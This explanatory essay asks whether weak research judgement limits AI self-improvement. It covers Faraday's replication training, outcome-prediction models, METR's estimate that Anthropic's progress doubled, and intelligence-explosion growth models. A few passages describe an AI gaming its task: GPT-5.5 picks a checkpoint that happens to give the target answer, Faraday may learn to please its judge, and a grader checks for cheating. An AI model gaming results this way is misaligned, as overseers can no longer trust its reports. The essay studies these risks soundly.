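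Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. One of his examples is a set of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety that experts and models have both rated. If the trend since 2023 continues, models would rate them as well as the experts in the first half of 2028. Another is a benchmark of realistic legal work, where GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of the tasks in March 2026 but GPT-6.2 could complete about 16 per cent by November.

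These examples make it hard to argue that models improve only at maths and programming, but they are less convincing about research. Rating someone else's argument is closer to what the AI reviewers did in the shadow evaluations, and those reviewers were already much better than the agents whose work they criticised. Todd also cites TasteVal, whose main version gives the model a score. He accepts that research taste may be improving more slowly than most abilities, but thinks it is probably still improving fast.

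The failures in the shadow evaluations may also be out of date. Opus 5.5 has since done much better than Opus 4.8 in TasteVal. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability, above the earlier trend's prediction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, also finds fast progress and adds that progress is getting harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with Epoch AI's July result that models didn't get better at a board game with practice. Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the median human player on average, although this alone doesn't show that they learn from practice.

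Results that record only success or failure can hide gradual progress. Successive agents might write steadily better papers and still be rejected every time until one paper is good enough to accept. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* similarly warns that ability on tasks that are hard to verify may build up unnoticed and then seem to appear suddenly. Repeating the shadow evaluations regularly, as Kapoor and Narayanan intend, would help detect gradual progress, especially if reviewers recorded what had improved as well as whether they would accept the paper.

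Todd also suggests that AI could get past the problem quickly by discovering more efficient learning algorithms. He thinks this is probably a verifiable task and could happen in as little as a year. InnovationEval set almost exactly that task. The models had a score to improve and thousands of GPU hours, but fell far short of SDPO. A model can see from its score that a new method has failed, but it still has to work out why and think of something better. The difficulty of judging success is therefore only part of what holds AI researchers back. The models tested, Sol and Fable 5, are no longer the leading ones, so the result doesn't rule out Todd's forecast.

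## Training research judgement from results: Faraday and related models

If developers can train a model to make better research decisions, as they already train models to write better code, then the self-improvement loop can improve judgement too, and poor judgement would limit the loop only until it improves. But it is hard to find something to train judgement on, because a program can't check whether an experiment was worth running in the way it can check whether code works. Since 2025, several groups have tried to solve this by training models on the results of past research.

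### Learning to repeat published experiments

Faraday, a model developed at Inherent, learned by repeating other people's research. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that this takes more judgement than it might seem to. A paper leaves out many details of how the work was done. Faraday also has much less computing power than most of the original researchers had, so it must decide what it can cut without losing the point of the experiment.

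The training worked like this:

1. Falck and colleagues chose 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in other sciences. For each task, software removed one results figure from a paper. Many papers had several suitable figures, so this produced 310 tasks, of which 242 were for training.
2. Faraday read the paper and the missing figure's caption. It then had up to an hour, and a seventh of one GPU, to reproduce the result. If the full experiment was too large, it had to design a smaller one that tested the same claim.
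3. Faraday planned the work and left the programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Faraday has 27 billion parameters, while GPT-5.5, which ran Codex in the final stages, has an estimated 5 trillion.
4. An AI judge, also running on GPT-5.5, gave each attempt a mark between 0 and 1. It considered how well the new figure matched the original and supported the paper's claim, but also whether the experiment really tested that claim and whether Faraday had cheated. Claude Opus 4.7 had written a marking guide for each task, which Faraday never saw.
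5. Faraday made eight attempts at each task. A variant of GRPO then made the choices in its better attempts more likely, with extra weight on the steps that the judge considered most important.

Falck and colleagues tested Faraday on the other 68 tasks, which came from fields such as chemistry and weather forecasting. Its average score was 8 per cent higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone and 6 per cent higher than Claude Opus 4.8's. It beat both on 60 per cent of these tasks, compared with 73 per cent of the machine-learning tasks, which it had practised on.

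Before training, the same small model with the same coding tool did worse than every other agent tested, so the gain came from practice, not just from having one model supervise another. Falck and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-5.5 by having Claude rewrite its instructions 24 times to address its mistakes. The final instructions described those mistakes accurately, but GPT-5.5 barely improved. This fits Kant's view that people can practise judgement but can't learn it from rules.

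In one task, Faraday had to show that a small neural network could learn to produce precisely timed signals. When the training failed, the coding agent started setting up the network by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to make the training work. GPT-5.5, working alone, nudged its network towards the right answer and then picked a saved version that happened to give that answer. Falck and colleagues took their examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead, so its advantage is usually smaller.

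### Did Faraday learn to do better research or to please the judge?

The same kind of judge scored Faraday in training and in testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that judge rewards. Falck and colleagues therefore asked experts to rank attempts without knowing which model had made them. Given two attempts at the same task, two experts put them in the same order about 65 per cent of the time, and the judge agreed with an expert about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The judge and a simpler version of it disagreed on these tasks, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks, but the judge is still a weak signal to train on.

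In another test, experts ranked Faraday's work above both rivals' in 29 of 41 comparisons, about twice as often as they would by chance. But Falck and colleagues included only attempts that the judge thought Faraday had clearly won. This is good evidence that Faraday's best work is better, but it doesn't show much about its average work.

It is also unclear how well the training carries over to larger projects. Falck and colleagues gave Faraday and Claude eight tasks with limits of up to eight hours and eight powerful GPUs. Faraday did better on five, but each model made only one attempt per task, and nobody checked the judge's marks against human opinion.

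More importantly for self-improvement, an early version of Faraday that had trained only with a weaker coding agent did better when given GPT-5.5 as its tool. A laboratory might therefore train a model's judgement once and keep benefiting as its coding agents improve, at least for a while.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a model to predict results before anyone runs the experiment. They collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. The method that did better on more benchmarks counted as the winner. The model predicted the winner from a description of each method, without the results.

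Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas and let it look up earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after its original training data ended. It picked the winner 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent without the extra training.

This comparison may exaggerate how much the model learned about research. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model chose the right one both times, so random guessing would score 25 per cent rather than 50. The untrained model may therefore have had some judgement that its inconsistent answers hid, and part of the gain may come from learning to choose the same method in both orders.

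Twenty-five experts judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have got 27 right. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair and hardly agreed with one another. Their votes matched their own group's majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 69 per cent if all five had guessed at random. The results are better evidence that people find such predictions very hard than that the model is good at them.

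The system also did fairly well on unpublished ideas, half of them from an AI system and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6 per cent), each comparing a new idea with an existing method, but random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the existing method won. If it usually won, always picking it might have done just as well.

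Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, later got similar results from a much smaller model. They trained it on public leaderboards, and it picked the better of two ideas 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5. Because the model is small, a laboratory could use it to screen a great many ideas. Even 64 per cent accuracy would be useful to a laboratory that could test only one idea from each pair, since choosing at random would find the better one only 50 per cent of the time.

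### Learning what a field values

Many research questions have no benchmark, so Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the training signal. They matched papers from the same field and period into about 720,000 pairs in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model was right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.7 per cent before training and slightly better than GPT-5.4. It did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. Models trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging mathematics and physics papers.

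Tong and colleagues then used one of these models as a judge to train another model to propose ideas. Other language models chose the new model's ideas over those of its untrained version about 80 per cent of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas. The model may have learned to propose better projects, or only to write abstracts that sound more important.

Jaffe and Sherburn group this work with TastyBench because it ranks completed papers. The abstracts usually describe the findings, which a researcher choosing a project can't know.

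In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) came closer to the researcher's position by withholding each paper's methods and results. The models were given only the paper's question and theoretical framing, and predicted which of four tiers of journal had published it. In management research, the best model was right 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.6 per cent for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members and 25 per cent for guessing.

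Gong and colleagues argue that journals' decisions reflect judgement that nobody has written down. Individual reviewers often disagree, but thousands of their decisions together produce a fairly stable ranking. Gong and colleagues think citations are a worse guide, because they build up over years and depend partly on where a paper appeared and whom its authors know. But journals' decisions also reflect fashion. If editors habitually rejected a certain kind of good idea, a model trained on their decisions would learn to reject it too.

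Scientists may not share a single taste that a model could learn. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposals, and some preferred different proposals from the same pair. This disagreement is a problem for a tool designed to match scientists' preferences, but it matters less for self-improving AI, where a good research decision is one that leads to a better system.

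### What the records leave out

Published research is mostly a record of what worked. A model trained on it gets few examples of a researcher recognising that an approach has failed, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. Falck and colleagues note that the process behind the figures in their papers "was simply never recorded". Faraday partly makes up for this by producing its own failures. It made roughly 50,000 attempts, 80 in each training round. But someone else had already chosen and answered each question, so Faraday never had to decide whether a question was worth asking. The papers were also well known and widely trusted, so it had little practice at discovering that a result doesn't hold up.

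Large projects are harder to learn from. Faraday's training took 659 rounds, and each attempt lasted an hour at most. If each attempt took six months, the same rounds would take about 330 years run one after another, and still decades if several rounds overlapped. A developer could try to train judgement on short projects and use it on long ones, but Faraday's eight longer tasks are too few to show how well this works.

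AI research has some advantages for training judgement from results. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helps, while biologists may have to wait longer for noisier results. They add that AI companies have "unmatched data" on how their own staff work. That data could include experiments that researchers abandoned and their messages explaining why.

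Anthropic has tested models' judgement using records of its own research. It chose moments where the human's next step could have been better, and compared that step with a model's suggestion. According to saanyaojha's *The Capitalist's Conscience*, Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and a newer model, Mythos Preview, beat it 64 per cent of the time by April 2026. The selection favoured the models, and the judge was also a Claude model, so the test doesn't show that the models were better researchers. But a laboratory could train a model on similar records.

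Such records are also becoming easier to collect, because software can log everything an agent tries, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. As agents run more of a laboratory's experiments, its record of failures will grow automatically. But the record will mostly cover the kinds of experiment that agents choose, so it may contain few examples of the ideas they overlook.

### Can data supply judgement?

Faraday comes close to a direct test of the claim that judgement can't come from data alone. The untrained model had read about research, and the trained one had also made research decisions and received marks for them. The trained model chose better, even in fields it hadn't practised in. Its practice consisted entirely of text, code and marks, which a developer can store and copy. So even if a defender of the claim replies that practice made the difference, not data, that gives no reason to think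 machines can't acquire judgement.

The prediction models are more direct evidence against the claim, because they learned from other people's results without running any experiments. They also learned without explanations. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning as well as the outcomes, it scored 48 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when it learned from the outcomes alone. Mule and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction. The poor quality of the explanations may be the reason, since Tong's models reason before they answer and still do well. Even so, a model can evidently pick up some tacit knowledge from outcomes alone, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such knowledge comes only from living in the world.

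The claim is more plausible for judgement that goes beyond what anyone can yet recognise as good. A judge running on GPT-5.5 marked Faraday's work, yet Faraday outperformed GPT-5.5 at the task. This is possible because recognising good research is often easier than doing it. But if the judge can't tell a brilliant experiment from a competent one, a model can't learn the difference from the judge's marks. The developer would then need results from the research itself, such as whether a new training method produced a better model.

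AI systems can generate enormous numbers of results from small experiments. But a laboratory makes far fewer decisions about which line of research to pursue for a year, and it rarely finds out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. For these decisions, the objection that machines can gain judgement only as fast as they gain experience is much stronger than the objection that data can't supply judgement.

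## Anthropic in 2026: how far AI has sped up AI research

AI that lacks good judgement can still speed up a laboratory if people with good judgement direct it. The most detailed outside evidence about a working laboratory comes from the evaluation group METR, which studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those people can state clearly and grade, so most are verifiable.

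### What METR saw and what the public can check

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

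METR's staff relied on records and interviews. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they didn't ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

Readers can check very little of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. The hidden evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

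### How METR measured the speed-up

The public part of the argument rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive Anthropic models rose before and after October 2025. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access to it.

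Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year, which would put the earlier trend at about 15 points a year.

The 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or how to build the index. For example, how much progress an improvement from 80 to 90 per cent on a benchmark represents depends on how much harder the remaining questions are. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models have also come close to the maximum score on a growing number of these benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

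When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

It is also unclear whether progress became permanently faster or jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. A bigger model could cause such a jump without any self-improvement loop. But the unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly afterwards, which makes a single jump less likely. dprkay found that the data also fit quite well with a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. So there is good evidence that progress sped up, but the factor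 of two could easily be wrong.

Most of METR's team thought two was about right, but said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also warned that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

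### How much of it was due to AI?

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. Its staff guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent. If the rate of progress had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and the rate without AI would be 1.2.

METR called this guess substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

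Employees' impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence of how far AI has sped up research. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026), a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already criticised the small sample, framing and coarse questions of the company's staff survey. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

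The cause matters for Anthropic's safety rules as well as for the theory. The company's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold already.

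### Who does which part of the work

Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. If that 26 per cent came on top of everything people were already doing, the total amount of work would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, what it was before. A 35 per cent increase is unlikely to double the pace of progress by itself. If METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, much of its contribution probably came from work that people supervised more closely.

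AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Code per engineer has grown roughly eightfold, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Two other results have more to do with judgement. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. This suggests that models have become much better at working out what somebody wants from a vague request. However, a person still set the goal, and a vague coding task is usually much easier to assess than a vague research question. Anthropic also compared models' next steps with its researchers' own. This is closer to testing research taste, but the comparison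 covered only moments when the human could have chosen better.

Models still have trouble finding out why something went wrong. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### What AI researchers expected a year earlier

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just before METR's two trends diverge. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

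The sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found many of the 182 researchers they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations, and only one in seven agreed to take part.

Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research projects, and eventually run whole projects on its own. One researcher at a leading company thought that a model that was really good at coding would be "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. If so, research taste adds little to the difficulty of automating research. The shadow evaluations suggest this was too optimistic, because the agents in them wrote working code but still produced papers that deserved rejection.

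Participants expected human oversight to limit progress during the first stage, when AI mainly helps people do their existing work. One professor predicted that people would still be the bottleneck once AI could run the full research cycle, and that companies would then try to remove them "by all means". A company might take people out of research decisions because they are slow, even if their judgement is still better than the models'.

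Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The companies' researchers know more about what their models can do, but they also have more incentive to believe in them, and the interviews can't show which explains the difference. Still, 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Of the 20 who gave a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected companies to keep the models were partly right, at least about Anthropic, since METR needed unreleased models to show that the acceleration had continued.

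### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks it points to much faster progress ahead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, first estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace:

1. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better software, such as improved training methods. Training compute has not grown any faster than before, so software must have more than doubled its pace. If software used to supply two thirds of progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If it used to supply half, it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra settles on a range of two to three, because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.
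2. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, so that progress depends on the square root of labour multiplied by compute. If only labour increases, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies their labour by about ten.

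She means that it is as if each researcher now lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, and could think, read and write ten times faster. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, which would lose a lot of time to coordination. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had proposed a similar standard when Anthropic suggested a fourfold gain in April. If the gain were that large, the company should be indifferent between having its AI and having staff who could do everything four times faster without it. According to the article, Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to be that useful at the time.

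Cotra points out that her estimate is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain staff reported in October. The match is only weak support, because people who vote with an emoji may be thinking about the tasks where AI helps most rather than all their work.

Cotra then considers what would happen if better AI made researchers faster still, so that they produced the next improvement sooner. She says that a naive extrapolation of this feedback loop leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the process would keep accelerating depends on conditions that growth models try to specify precisely, and a single doubling over a noisy year can't establish that those conditions hold.

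### Could extra computing explain it?

Karthik Tadepalli has raised probably the most serious objection. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but a laboratory also uses compute to test ideas. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to also give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that allowing for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

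The calculation uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, though Tadepalli says that the result does not depend on it:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress doubles if labour and research compute both double, but if only labour doubles, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is less than half of the increase. To double progress without more compute, labour would need to grow to about 3.5 times its original level.

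If half the acceleration came from additional compute, the feedback loop between AI and its own improvement is weaker than it looks, and AI has added much less than a tenfold increase in labour. AI may still have caused the whole speed-up over the past year, because Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute if AI had not been writing more experiments. But Cotra's extrapolation depends on each improvement helping to produce the next. Anthropic can run better software on the chips it already has, while additional chips cost money and take time to obtain.

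Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of an intelligence explosion, took a more moderate view of METR's results in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He says the results should make people expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but only moderately raise the chance that an explosion will follow. He argues that Anthropic has already doubled its pace by adding labour without running short of compute, which rules out the most pessimistic theories about bottlenecks. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence against those theories, because compute for experiments grew too. Davidson also thinks a shortage of compute could still slow progress later, and that some new methods may work only in larger training runs.

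### Judgement or extra labour?

None of these estimates shows whether AI has taken over the judgement in AI research. METR's evidence mostly suggests that it hasn't. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life" which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

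Brinsa reports one researcher's account that shows how AI can speed up research without choosing its direction. Programming an idea used to take up to two days, so people skipped some experiments. With AI doing the programming, they tried far more ideas. The researcher still came up with the ideas and presumably decided what the results meant.

AI also reduced the need for judgement in this case, because a researcher who can set up experiments quickly can try doubtful ideas too, much as Karpathy's agent did. But when there aren't enough chips to run every experiment, she has to choose carefully again, and poor choices waste computing time instead of programming time.

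Hiring, which another researcher considered the main cause of the speed-up, would have added human judgement as well as human labour.

Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code and staff feel twelve times faster, but the company's models improve only about twice as fast. A shortage of judgement is not needed to explain a gap of this size. Cotra calculates that limited compute and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are enough to turn a tenfold increase in labour into a doubling of progress.

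Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This counts against the idea that a shortage of judgement is about to halt the speed-up. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR examined research taste separately. METR's main estimate also comes from well-specified tasks, where any lack of judgement in the models would be hardest to see. Chan and colleagues say that nobody yet has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest.

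The dispute about how much labour AI has added also affects whether we should think AI has contributed judgement. Suppose researchers used to spend a fifth of their time deciding what to try and working out what the results meant. If AI did everything else instantly but didn't help with either of these, they could get at most five times as much done. A genuine tenfold gain would therefore mean that AI had sped up this work too, unless it had taken less than a tenth of their time. A gain of two or three times, which is closer to what Tadepalli's argument implies, wouldn't require AI to have contributed any judgement.

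Anthropic could investigate this directly by recording how its researchers divide their time and how often they follow a model's suggestion about what to do next. It could also let models choose the experiments for some projects and people choose them for others, with the same compute and coding agents. If the company learned as much from the projects directed by models as from the others, it would have good evidence that it had automated some of the judgement as well as the labour.

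## Growth models: what happens if judgement stays scarce

Suppose AI does all the work of AI research except deciding what to try and what the results mean, which people continue to do. If human judgement takes up a share j of research time, and everything else goes s times faster, the total speed-up is:

1 ÷ (j + (1 − j) ÷ s)

A 100-day project might include ten days of human judgement. If AI does the other 90 days' work a hundred times faster, that work takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9, which is about nine times faster. Computer scientists use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

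| Share of time spent on human judgement | Speed-up if the rest goes 10 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If research still depends on human judgement, faster machines eventually add almost nothing. Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. But if human judgement takes up a tenth of research time now and can't be sped up, that workforce could make research at most ten times faster.

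The formula assumes that AI doesn't help with judgement at all, and that each project needs as much of it as before. Either assumption could be wrong. A model that drafted sensible plans might halve the time people spend on decisions, which would double the ceiling. But faster experiments produce more results for people to interpret, which would lower the ceiling. The formula also assumes that people and machines take turns. A researcher could plan one project while machines work on others, but if judgement used to take a tenth of her time, she still can't direct more than ten times as many projects as before.

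With a tenfold speed-up, a decade of research would take a year. But the pace would then stay at that level until people needed less time for judgement.

### Can more experiments make up for worse choices?

In TasteVal, the test of how well models choose experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn instead describe taste as a multiplier on experimental compute, so doubling a researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling the compute available. On this view, a laboratory can make up for worse choices by running more experiments, and slow human judgement doesn't set a ceiling.

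A model with worse judgement than people can still get more useful results if it can run enough experiments. Suppose one in ten experiments chosen by people gives a useful result, compared with one in forty chosen by a model, but people only have time to choose 1,000 a year. With enough chips for 1,000 experiments a year, people would get 100 useful results and the model would get 25. With enough chips for 10,000, people would still get 100, but the model would get 250.

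This only works if someone can recognise the 250 useful results among the 10,000, which is easy with a reliable score and hard without one. Extra chips also don't provide more rounds of learning from the results. In most of these models, a laboratory would be short of chips anyway, because the explosion comes from better software alone and the supply of chips hardly grows. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

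Economists can express both assumptions with one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, no number of experiments can make up for a shortage of judgement. At σ = 1, the inputs are multiplied together, so enough experiments can make up for almost any shortage.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the cases in between. If only people can do a share j of research tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise a laboratory's research effort to at most this many times what its people could do alone:

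(1 ÷ j)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

With j = 0.1, the ceiling is 10 at σ = 0, as before, about 370 at σ = 0.61 (Tadepalli's main assumption) and about 760,000 at σ = 0.83 (the top of Tadepalli's range). The differences are smaller if the AI workforce is limited. If AI supplied a hundred times as much labour as the human staff, research effort would rise about 10-fold at σ = 0, 68-fold at σ = 0.61 and 82-fold at σ = 0.83.

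Two people could therefore agree that a tenth of research tasks will always need a human, and still disagree by a factor of seven about what the same AI workforce would achieve. The evidence does little to settle this. Tadepalli took the value 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy. Models like this usually rely on data about how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. Estimates for research labour and research compute range from no substitution to easy substitution, and they don't measure judgement separately. A laboratory could learn more by giving similar projects different mixtures of human direction and computing power, then checking whether more computing power made up for less direction.

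### When each improvement speeds up the next

So far the speed-up has been fixed, but the self-improvement loop could make it grow. Chan and colleagues describe the strength of this loop with two numbers. The first, λ, measures how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. Lambert expects a lot of this kind of waste, with more repetition as a laboratory adds agents and compute. The second number, β, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing one by the other gives the returns to research effort:

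r = λ ÷ β

Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour that the same chips provide. If r is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress stays steady, and if r is below 1, progress slows.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third lies entirely above 1, the level below which the loop fades.

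Chan and colleagues used averages across the three areas (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than today after about a year and a half.

A λ of 1.40 looks too high, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas growth models usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from more chips. If r stayed the same but λ were 1, reaching ten times the pace would take nearly two years, and if r were below 1, the pace would never get that high.

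These estimates apply only after full automation, because research labour doesn't grow in step with the software until then. If people still do some of the work, doubling the AI's efficiency doesn't double the labour available for their part. An r above 1 therefore describes what would happen if AI had already acquired enough judgement to do research without people, and isn't evidence that AI will acquire it.

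### More copies or more kinds of task

The usual growth models also add up researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe, because adding more people may not help if none of them can see which problem matters.

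Chan and colleagues give a similar point as a reason r might be higher than estimated. If a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace one genius, making AI more capable helps more than running more copies. Both points can be true, because a lack of good judgement would make the loop harder to start, and each improvement in judgement would then strengthen it more than the usual models predict.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much of that work AI does with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI gets faster at the tasks it can already do, and people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

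If AI never acquired judgement, the capability condition would fail. Research effort would approach its ceiling, new ideas would keep getting harder to find, and progress would eventually slow. The slowdown could still come after a very large burst of progress, since the ceiling may be in the hundreds. But an explosion can occur in this model without AI ever taking over every task, if the share of tasks that needs people shrinks quickly enough.

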